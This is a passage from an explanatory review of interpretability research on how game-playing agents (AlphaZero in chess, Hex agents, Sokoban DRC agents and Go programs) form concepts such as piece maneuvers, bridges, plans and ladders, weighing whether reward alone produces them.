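In one example from Schut and colleagues, Black's king on f8 is weak, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 (Qc1) to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to reorganize, but according to the researchers it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. If the search rejected a line that starts with the rook capture, then v·z must be at least as high at every step of the Qc1 line as at the same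 step of the rejected line, so v has to reflect how the plan develops as well as its first move. The researchers then look for other positions, which they call prototypes of the concept, where the chosen and inferior lines satisfy the same inequalities. They describe this concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

Comparing good and inferior lines can also pick up differences unrelated to why one line is better. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, measured this problem in language models. They showed each model four positions from good lines and four from inferior lines, and asked for a rule that separated them. One rule from Claude Fable 5 checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. To expose such rules, they used "nearby negatives", which follow a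 good line for its first moves and then replace a later move with one that loses the advantage. The queen rule held in every nearby negative. They scored each rule by its lowest accuracy on unseen good positions, inferior positions and nearby negatives, and Fable 5's rules averaged 3.1 percent. The average rose to 29.6 percent when the model first collected rules that held more often in winning than in losing positions, then selected from those.

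Schut and colleagues partly guard against this. Some of their inferior lines branch off from the chosen line only after one or more moves, so the two share their first positions, much as nearby negatives do. But they use these lines to fit v, whereas Press and Golubev use theirs only for testing. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach by learning a dictionary of features that distinguish good lines from inferior ones.

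### Filtering for teachability and novelty

In a layer with 16,384 activations, many vectors satisfy the inequalities from one position, and many of those vectors apply to no other position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only vectors that passed two filters.

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable to another network. The teacher is the fully trained AlphaZero. The student is an earlier version of the same network, the latest one that agreed with the teacher's preferred move in less than 20 percent of the concept's prototypes. The researchers split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, then trained the student to lower

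loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

over the training positions x. Here π is a network's probability distribution over moves, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. The researchers then counted how often student and teacher preferred the same move in the test positions. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

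The students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level on the test positions that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. However, they also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did, so some of what they learned from the prototypes was useful well beyond the concept.

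This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate vectors. The second filter, for novelty, removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original set.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters. The researchers ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied, u₁ʰ, u₂ʰ and so on for the human games and u₁ᵃ, u₂ᵃ and so on for AlphaZero's. They then tried to rebuild v as a weighted sum of the first k directions from each source:

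novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The first term is the smallest possible error using the human directions, and the second is the smallest possible error using AlphaZero's. A concept passed if the difference was positive for every k tested.

A positive score shows that v can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from this sample of human games. It doesn't show that no human has the concept. Grandmasters may know an idea but reject it in serious games, or they may rarely reach positions that call for it. The comparison also favors AlphaZero's games because the researchers fitted v to positions taken from them.

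A separate measurement has a similar weakness. In layer 19, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. At the input, the two sets spanned almost the same number (728 and 730). Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. But the network learned from games like AlphaZero's, so it may represent familiar kinds of position in more detail.

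### The study with four grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger's post on Lichess. All four have held some kind of world championship title. Schut and colleagues gave each of them a different set of three or four concepts, with about four positions per concept in each test.

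In phase 1, the grandmasters chose a move in each position and explained their thinking. In phase 2, they studied the same positions and the lines AlphaZero had calculated for them. In phase 3, they solved new positions for the same concepts. The researchers assigned positions to phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

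| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues write that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this range seems to count the phase 1 positions again in phase 2. Judging by the scores, three of the players saw 24 different positions and the fourth saw 31.

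Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any results with these counts and a net gain of 11 positions. If the correct standard error is close to 0.3, an average gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is considerably weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

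The players' comments were mostly admiring. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One found the positions "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do", and another, even after seeing a solution, called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

### Practice and calculation as explanations

A dozen AlphaZero solutions may have taught the grandmasters something more general than the concepts, namely that the right answer in this kind of test is often a quiet or strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possible priming but reply that players at this level should be harder to prime than weaker players, because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. That is plausible, but the same players missed three-quarters of the moves in phase 1, so a general hint could still have helped them considerably.

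The experiment with student networks controlled for general practice by also training students on random positions, but the human study had no such control. Since the players studied different concepts, the researchers could also have tested each player on another player's concepts. Equal improvement on both sets would suggest an effect of general practice, while a larger gain on the concepts a player had studied would suggest that the player had learned them.

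The Lichess post raises another objection, that a grandmaster may know the relevant idea and still miss the move because of a calculation mistake. In its example, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, Black attacks it by playing the pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. Black's pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7, which weakens the defense of Black's king. Several moves later, White can come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

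Every strong player knows about provoking a weakness, but seeing that this particular weakness makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later takes calculation, and AlphaZero calculates far more than a person can. However, the student networks chose their moves without any search and still improved on positions they had not seen, so at least some of the knowledge in the prototypes can take the form of pattern recognition. It is less certain whether the grandmasters acquired the same patterns. On the concept that includes this position, one of them went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

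### New concepts or new combinations

Schut and colleagues concede that elements of the bishop concept are known from other contexts, but write that their combination surprised the players. In a second prototype of the concept, White prepares a pawn sacrifice next to its own king. The researchers admit that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. When they mapped how the concept relates to known ones, they found links to space and to recapturing material.

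The idea behind Qc1 is to move pieces from one side of the board to the other, which is common in chess but unusual when an attack on the king seems to be available. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in when they treat an idea as relevant. For example, AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

If a concept is any function of the position, a new rule for when to apply an old idea is a new concept. A stricter test would check whether v is a weighted sum of the vectors for familiar concepts such as space and mobility. The novelty filter doesn't test this, because it measures how well v can be rebuilt from directions in human games rather than from the vectors of human concepts.

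Hewitt and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the chess study, interpret its results more boldly. They describe the concepts as alien but learnable, and argue that people need new words for what such systems know. They consider the objection that existing words are enough, since a longer description can often replace a new term. They accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but think it would be too cumbersome to use.

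The distinction between new concepts and new combinations of familiar ones matters less for explaining where AlphaZero's concepts came from. Researchers also dispute whether reward creates skills in language models or only recombines old ones, but language models start from human text. AlphaZero started from random parameters, so self-play must have produced the familiar parts as well as any new combination of them.

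AlphaZero's moves may not depend on these vectors. Neither filter tests whether changing the activations along v changes the preferred move. Teaching with prototypes shows that the selected positions are instructive, which could be true even if v only correlates with whatever AlphaZero uses to choose moves.

The teachability filter also limits how much the study can help decide between the strong and restricted claims. A concept passed only if a weaker network could learn it by gradient descent from a modest number of examples. Learnable feedback therefore exists for every concept that passed, and both claims predict that a system trained like AlphaZero can form such concepts.

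## Hex: patterns the search uses before the network encodes them

AlphaZero's policy network learns by copying its own tree search, so the search might choose moves that fit a concept before the network represents it. The chess studies measured when concepts appeared in the network, but not in the search. *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied both in the board game Hex and found that the agent's moves improved before the network's representations did. It also found two concepts that the agent never fully learned to act on, although it played almost perfectly.

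### Bridges

Hex players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and the stones never move. On a 9×9 board with columns a to i and rows 1 to 9, White wins by linking column a to column i with an unbroken chain of stones, and Black wins by linking row 1 to row 9. A player can block the opponent completely only by finishing their own chain, so there are no draws.

Seymour's strategy guide *Hex* describes a game in which White has stones on c6 and e5. They don't touch each other, but the empty cells d5 and d6 each touch both. If Black plays in one of these cells, White can join the stones by playing in the other, so they are effectively connected. This pattern is called a bridge. A series of bridges from one edge to the other wins the game as long as no two of them share an empty cell. If two did, Black could break into both with one stone, and White may be able to repair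 only one.

A tree search can complete a bridge correctly without a concept of one. Suppose this bridge is the only gap left in White's chain, Black has just played d5, and Black will win next turn unless White wins now. There are perhaps 60 empty cells, so a search that examines 64 positions could try nearly every move once, and it would score d6 as a win under the rules of the game. Training then makes the policy network favor d6 in this position.

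The same pattern appears elsewhere on the board in other Hex games. A network that detects two stones of one color with two empty cells between them can match the search targets in all of these positions. A detector that works only near the center would already match some of the targets, so the network can learn from this feedback.

### Testing moves and activations

Jones (2021) trained the agents for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using a small, fast version of AlphaZero. The main agent has eight layers of 512 neurons and searches 64 positions per move. Playing Black, it won 92 percent of its games against MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on a 9×9 board. Black moves first and cannot lose with perfect play, so the agent must have made a losing mistake in the other 8 percent.

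Lovering and colleagues tested nine concepts:

- The bridge and three larger patterns (the crescent, trapezoid and span) guarantee a connection between stones.
- Edge patterns guarantee a connection from a stone to an edge of the board.
- Two concepts concern ladders, which are sequences of forced moves along an edge. A bottleneck is a defensive formation that leads to a ladder, and an escape is a stone already in the ladder's path that lets the attacker connect.
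- Dead cells and captured cells are places where a move achieves nothing. Lovering and colleagues call these the negative concepts.

For each concept, the researchers fitted linear probes at 20 training checkpoints. They used 2,500 boards, about 2,000 to fit each probe and 500 to test it. As a control, they used boards with shuffled cells. Shuffling keeps the stones but breaks up the patterns.

They also tested the agent's moves in 100 positions per concept. For the seven connecting concepts, they chose positions where using the concept was the only way to win. The agent passed fewer tests when other moves could also win, but because it often wins by a roundabout route, those failures don't show that it had misjudged the pattern.

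### Which improved first

The researchers recorded when each measure first rose 5 percent above its baseline. Test scores for the agent's moves reached this mark before the probe scores did, and *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* concludes that tree search discovers the concepts before the network learns to encode them. The policy network's preferred moves, chosen without search, also passed the tests more often as training went on. The supplement repeats the main analyses on three other agents, with two to eight layers, and reports a similar pattern.

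The order is suggestive, but a 5 percent rise may not mean the same thing on both measures. A yes-or-no probe can be right half the time by guessing, while a random move among dozens will rarely be right, so the two scores have different baselines. A linear probe may also miss an early version of a concept that the network already uses. A fairer comparison would use the same tests to find when the search's moves and the policy network's own moves each improve.

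The length of the delay is also hard to judge because Jones saved checkpoints at exponentially growing intervals of computation. If each checkpoint took 1.5 times as much computation as the one before, for example, the tenth of 20 would come after about 2 percent of the total. A gap of a few checkpoints late in training could therefore cover most of the run.

Lovering and colleagues also did not test causation by changing the activations that encode a bridge and checking whether the agent stopped completing bridges. Jenner and colleagues ran this kind of test for look-ahead in chess. The probing and behavioral tests in Hex show that the concept can be read from the network's activations and that the agent acts as if it has the concept, but not that its moves depend on what the probe reads.

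### How search makes the result of a game learnable

Other experiments support the proposed mechanism more directly. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed a method much like AlphaZero's and tested it on 9×9 Hex. In their account, search finds good plans for individual positions, and the network generalizes them to other positions.

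A network first learned to imitate an unguided search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. After about 400,000 examples, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without searching. It had evidently stored much of what the search had to work out anew each time. When a policy network trained in this way guided the search, the search won 97 percent of its games against the unguided version. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent.

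Anthony and colleagues then continued training the same network in two ways, either on new search targets or with REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns from game results without search. The network trained on search targets improved faster and became stronger. But both versions started from a network that had already imitated search, so the comparison doesn't show whether REINFORCE could have discovered the bridge without search. Search is not always necessary for such discoveries, since an agent trained on the puzzle game Sokoban learned planning concepts from reward without search.

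Search also affects which positions the learner encounters. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated this effect from the effect of better training targets. They tested MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment, on eight tasks including 9×9 Go. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the full system gets 100.

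| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (looks one step ahead to make targets) | 46.7 |
| Only to make the policy's targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7 |

Choosing better moves during training helped almost as much as making better targets. In Hex, search could therefore help the network learn about bridges partly by producing games in which bridges decide the result.

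All of this fits the restricted claim. As in chess, search turns one delayed result into feedback on every move, and a network that roughly encodes the bridge can match that feedback better than one that doesn't encode it at all.

Search supplies useful feedback only if it looks far enough ahead. This complicates a possible defense of the strong claim, that search is part of the optimization and the bridge is therefore just another concept that optimization pressure produced. In a 13×13 Hex experiment, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used a heuristic that estimates how far a player is from connecting. The heuristic treats two stones in a bridge as still one stone short of a connection. In one run against a similar heuristic without search, search with this heuristic won 11.5 percent of games with 100 simulations per move, 25 percent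 with 200, 59 percent with 800, and every game with 1,600. The paper attributes the improvement to deeper search finding bridges and forks that the heuristic misses. Training targets taken from the shallower searches would often have been worse than the heuristic's own choice.

### Dead cells and moves that cost nothing

*The Combinatorial Game Theory of Rex+* (2026) defines a cell as dead if, however the players fill the other cells, the winner is the same whether the cell is black, white or empty. A player has captured a set of cells if they can answer every enemy move inside it with a move that makes the enemy's stone dead.

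In Seymour's example, row 1 is Black's edge, and a black stone on c2 captures the empty cells c1 and d1. If White plays c1, Black replies d1, and the only neighbors of c1 still open to White are b1 and b2. Those two cells touch each other, so a white chain gains nothing by passing through c1. Black is connected to the edge through d1 and doesn't need c1.

Seymour advises never playing in dead cells. According to *From Images to Connections* (2023), the program MoHex 2.0 stores patterns of dead and captured cells and uses them during its search. Filling in these cells doesn't change the evaluation of the position, and it leaves fewer moves to consider.

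Lovering and colleagues placed such patterns on the board and let the agent play the rest of the game against itself. The agent passed a test only if it avoided the useless cells until the game ended. The fully trained agent still failed 25 percent of the tests, and its network encoded the two negative concepts less well than the connecting ones.

The likely reason is that a wasted move often doesn't reduce the reward. The agent's loss function has no term for winning quickly, so a win in 30 moves is worth as much as a win in 20. In one position from self-play, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed a win, and most of its possible moves had estimated values above 0.98. In 49 of 100 continuations, the agent took more moves than it needed. When all moves have about the same estimated value, the search tends to visit those the policy network already rates as most probable, so the search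 target mostly repeats the network's existing probabilities. If the network already gives high probability to moves in dead cells, training does little to correct this.

Anthony and colleagues regard this tolerance as an advantage. Training on the whole distribution of search visits, instead of only the chosen move, penalizes errors less when moves are about equally strong. A network trained this way was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained on chosen moves, even though it was no better at predicting those moves. A limited network can then become more accurate where the choice of move matters, while remaining inaccurate among moves of similar strength.

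But reward can discourage playing in a dead cell while the game is still undecided, because the move amounts to skipping a turn and can turn a win into a loss. A search that looks far enough ahead will reject the move, and the network will learn to avoid it. The agent could learn this from the consequences of particular moves without learning a general concept that also applies once the game is decided.

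The 25 percent figure may therefore overstate what the agent has failed to learn. The tests continue to the end of the game, so they can include moves by a player who has effectively lost and cannot gain from any move. A winning player also sometimes has to fill captured cells. In Seymour's example, Black's stone on c2 is effectively connected to the edge, but if White refuses to resign, Black must eventually play c1 or d1 to complete the chain. A better test would count only moves made while a wasted turn could still change the winner. Training another agent with a small penalty for every extra move would test whether indifference is the cause. If it is, that agent should avoid dead cells more often and encode them better.

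The weak encoding of dead cells is not evidence against the strong claim, which covers only concepts that the goal requires. An agent can win at Hex while wasting moves in positions it has already won. A missing concept can count against the strong claim only if researchers first show that the agent needed it to earn more reward. The result does rule out the looser idea that strong play brings with it every concept that experts find useful.

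A program can still play badly because it hasn't learned that something is irrelevant. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones to Go positions without changing who should win. Strong programs then chose moves that even beginners could recognize as bad. This may be because self-play rarely produces such pointless stones, so the programs had little training in ignoring them.

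The boards in the Hex study have a similar weakness. Lovering and colleagues generated them to contain particular patterns, and some of the boards may never occur in self-play. A network could therefore represent dead cells in its own games but not on these boards. However, unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the network encoded the negative concepts less well, because the boards for bridges and the other connecting patterns were also artificial.

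## Sokoban: planning concepts learned from reward without search

AlphaZero, Leela and the Hex agents all learned from search targets, so their concepts may come as much from tree search as from reward. Experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban help separate the two. An agent trained on the game from reward alone, without search, learned to represent a plan and act on it.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target square. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 × 8 squares. Moving into a box pushes it one square, if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can never be moved, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. Some pushes look like progress but make the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box onto a target at the entrance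 to a corridor when this cuts the player off from another box farther in.

### The agent and its rewards

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained their agent by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning that it has no separate model of how its actions change the board and doesn't search through future positions. They call its network a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The main version has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates a square's numbers mostly from those of the same square and its neighbors, using the same weights everywhere. Before each move, it makes three runs through the layers, each called a tick, and its memory carries over to the next move. The design includes neither the rules of Sokoban nor a planning algorithm.

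The rewards are:

- +10 for completing the level
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
- −0.01 for every step

After a move a, training changes the parameters θ in proportion to

(g − v) ∇_θ log π_θ(a)

Here π_θ(a) is the probability the network gave to the move, and v is its estimate of the reward still to come. g is a better estimate, made after the move by adding the rewards of the next steps to the network's estimate of the rest. If g is higher than v, the move becomes more probable, and if it is lower, less probable. This signal evaluates only the move the agent made, whereas a search target compares many possible moves.

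The feedback is still much denser than a win or a loss. A beginner that pushes one box onto a target by luck earns +1, even if it never completes a level. That reward can mislead the agent, because the fatal push at the corridor entrance earns +1 too. But the agent discounts later rewards by 3 percent per step, so a +10 reward 30 steps away still counts for about 4. Avoiding the trap therefore yields more reward if the agent can solve the rest of the level.

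After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. Three networks with built-in structure for planning solved between 56 and 84 percent. The agent also solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty when the researchers made it wait for a few steps before its first move. The extra time should help an agent that plans, but it might also help one that follows learned rules of thumb and needs several rounds of computation to choose a move.

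### Two concepts for every square

To find out whether the agent really plans, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the activations of a similar DRC agent. They probed for two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five values:

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
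- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both concepts describe what the agent is going to do, but they are still functions of the board and the agent's memory. These determine the rest of the episode, because the game involves no chance and the trained agent always makes its most probable move.

The smallest probes use only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. Bush and colleagues scored probes by F1 instead of accuracy, because a probe could be right about most squares by always predicting "never". For "up", F1 combines the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are correct with the share of true "up" squares it labels correctly. A perfect score is 1. The ranges below cover the four directions, and the network's scores come from its middle layer.

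| Concept | Squares the probe reads | F1 from the network | F1 from the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box push direction | 3 × 3 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3 × 3 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

The scores for the raw board were bound to be low, because a box's route depends on walls and targets outside the few squares that a probe takes as input. The network has gathered that information and stored it at the relevant square.

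Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of moves. Probes trained on a whole layer to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead were only slightly more accurate than probes trained on the raw board. The plan seems to be a map of routes, without an explicit order of moves.

### How the plan grows

Probes read after every tick show the agent's planned routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, often with several routes growing at once. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked its own way to another box. Within a few ticks, the agent switched to a longer route. In other levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

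Bush and colleagues picked these examples from levels they had designed themselves, but they also tested the agent more systematically on 80 levels with the corridor trap described earlier, varying the corridor's length. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking time when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was ten, and three when it was fourteen. This is what we would expect if the agent builds its route backward from the far end of the corridor and changes its first move only once the route reaches the entrance.

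Planning can also continue while the agent moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a two-layer agent started with less complete plans than a four-layer agent but caught up over the next few steps.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. Without intervention, it took the short path. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. The intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long path. In another 200 levels, they used the same method to try to change the route of a box. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

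| Layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the agent's usual choice. But disturbance probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In another experiment, the agent failed all of a further 200 levels with the corridor trap when it had no thinking time. Adding the vectors for the right directions enabled it to solve levels it had failed, which a random disturbance is unlikely to do.

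Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on their own DRC agent, trying to change single moves on difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49 percent of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure was 82.5 percent. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck. For the agent's own path, the two figures were only 7 and 21 percent.

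This seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who found the agent's path easier to change than a box's route. The difference probably comes from the levels. The group that ran the 2024 tests noted in a later study that the plan for the agent's path affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent began by walking, while many of the moves in the harder test were pushes.

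Some of the agent's behavior also makes sense only if it depends on the plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles start within the first five steps, when the plan is often still poor, and that the plan improves faster during them than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Training had apparently taught it to accept a small penalty in exchange for time to plan.

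### The mechanism in the weights

The later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the same network builds its plan. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers per square, and the values of any one of these numbers across the board form a map called a channel. Of the 96 channels, 59 contain parts of the plan. One, for example, is active on squares where the agent will later push a box to the right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen plan channels.

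The plan develops as follows:

1. The network activates pushes that lead away from each box and pushes that lead toward each target.
2. Weights between neighboring squares extend these routes. If "push right" is active on a square, they activate it on the next square to the right when working forward from a box, or to the left when working backward from a target. Weaker weights let a route turn a corner.
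3. Obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The weights in step 2 encode the rule that pushing a box right moves it one square right. Nobody gave the agent this rule. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, the agent could solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids (including the outer walls). They found the same kind of mechanism in four other networks trained from different random parameters.

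However, the agent did not learn every concept that its reward might seem to require. This version lost 0.1 reward per step, so shorter routes earned more, but the plan channels do not record how long a route is. The agent instead learned to favor the route that connects its box to a target first, a proxy for length that gives the right answer in most levels. The researchers exploited this proxy to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

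The two studies differ on whether the agent searches. The 2024 study concluded with low confidence that it does not, because the researchers found no sign that the agent assigns values to several complete plans and picks the best. The 2025 study argues that the activations in the plan channels act as such values, and so calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as search. On either view, the agent represents future pushes and uses these representations to choose its moves.

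### What the reward had to supply

Interventions on Leela had shown that the network uses a concept of future moves, but Leela had learned from recorded searches. The Sokoban agent learned only from rewards and its own estimates of them, so such concepts can form without tree search.

The concepts appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues tested the network after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and the probes' scores rose most in that period. The agent also began to benefit from thinking time as the scores rose. This timing alone is weak evidence that the concepts caused the benefit, since many abilities improve together early in training.

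The mechanism suggests why this reward could teach planning. A network that can extend a route by only two squares will push some nearby boxes onto targets, so it will earn +1 more often than a network with no plan. Because the same weights apply on every square, an improvement learned on short routes also helps with long ones. If this conjecture about training is right, a partly formed plan scores better than none, as the restricted claim requires.

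The network's design probably helped too, because its memory has the same layout as the board and Sokoban's rules involve only neighboring squares. When Guez and colleagues replaced this memory with one that had no spatial layout, the agent solved 74 percent of unseen levels instead of 99. Memory that persists between moves may not be essential, though, because Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same two concepts in a more conventional network that processes each board from scratch in 24 blocks. That network also keeps a separate set of activations for each square.

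All these agents received +1 for each box on a target, so the results don't show whether a plan would form if the only reward came from completing a level. The answer may depend on how often an agent completes levels early in training. When Guez and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 levels instead of 900,000, the agents solved a smaller share of levels, even among those they had trained on. The researchers suggest that a large collection acts as a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels prepares the agent for harder ones.

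An experiment could remove the +1 rewards but keep all 900,000 levels. If the agent still formed a plan, the easy levels might have supplied the missing feedback, so the result would be consistent with both claims. Removing the easiest levels as well would make the reward rare. If the restricted claim is right, the agent would then form no plan even with far more than 250 million steps of training, whereas if the strong claim is right, it eventually would.

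## Go: ladders and circular groups

The Sokoban agent learned to extend a route one square at a time, and the same rule worked for long routes. The ladder, a pattern in Go, calls for a similar skill, but programs that beat top professionals learned it late or only in part. They also misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, a mistake human players easily avoid.

### Liberties and ladders

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. At the end, each player scores the points they occupy or surround.

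A ladder begins when an attacker leaves a group with a single liberty. The defender adds a stone there, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. These moves repeat in a zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge, where it runs out of new liberties and the attacker captures it. But if the defender already has a stone in the path, the group connects to it and escapes, and the attacker has a long line of weak stones to defend. One stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide the outcome of a sequence of 30 or more moves.

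AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero, learned Go in 2017, starting from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it discovered standard corner openings, endgame play and capturing races within three days of self-play. To their surprise, it understood ladders, one of the first things people learn about the game, only much later in training.

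Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, studied this more closely with Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. An early version of their program won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. To test ladders, they took 100 games containing them from a server where that version had played. They rotated and reflected the decisive position from each game to make eight variants, and measured how often the main network chose a losing move at different stages of training.

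The network improved while the learning rate (the size of each training step) stayed fixed, got worse whenever the researchers lowered it, and then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally helped, but mistakes remained even late in training. Tian and colleagues show the mistake rates only as a graph and conclude that the program never fully mastered ladders. The positions came from decisive moments in real games, so they may be harder than ordinary ladders.

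Other skills needed far less training, which counts against too little training as the explanation. By about 125,000 of 1.5 million training steps, the rate at which the network matched professionals' moves had levelled off at about 46 percent. Extending training to two million steps at a still lower learning rate hardly made the program stronger.

### Why ladders are hard to learn

ELF OpenGo's network is convolutional. Each layer computes the activations at a point from the previous layer's activations at that point and its immediate neighbors, using the same weights everywhere on the board, so information can travel only one point per layer. The network has 20 blocks of two layers each, which is enough for a signal to cross the board, and it can probably represent the concept of a working ladder. The Sokoban agent reused its weights at every tick, so it could apply a rule for extending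 a route by one square many times. In a network like ELF OpenGo's, each layer has its own weights, so the network may have to learn the same step separately in many layers.

Facebook AI (2019) suggests that each extra length of ladder probably requires extra training. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks memorize particular situations instead of learning a general rule.

Tree search doesn't easily fill the gap. Facebook AI points out that even if every correct move has a high probability, the chance of picking all of them in a long sequence is low. At 90 percent per move, for example, a random continuation gets 30 in a row right only about 4 percent of the time. Tree search does better than random sampling, but it may abandon the line before reaching the decisive stone if the value network misjudges the ladder halfway across the board.

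A network can learn only partly from the feedback that ladders give. If it can read five steps ahead, it will judge short ladders correctly and win some games as a result. In a long ladder, a network that stops reading one step before the decisive stone may do little better than guess. If the restricted claim is right, progress from short ladders to long ones should be slow. This fits Facebook AI's account, but nobody has shown that the errors in ELF OpenGo's test grow with a ladder's length.

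The network's architecture also matters. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one that replaced three of them with transformer blocks, which can pass information directly between any two points. They trained both on a million games by strong human players, then fitted a probe to each to predict whether the defender escapes from a ladder. On 166,500 test positions, the probe was 59 percent accurate on the convolutional network and 80 percent accurate on the mixed one.

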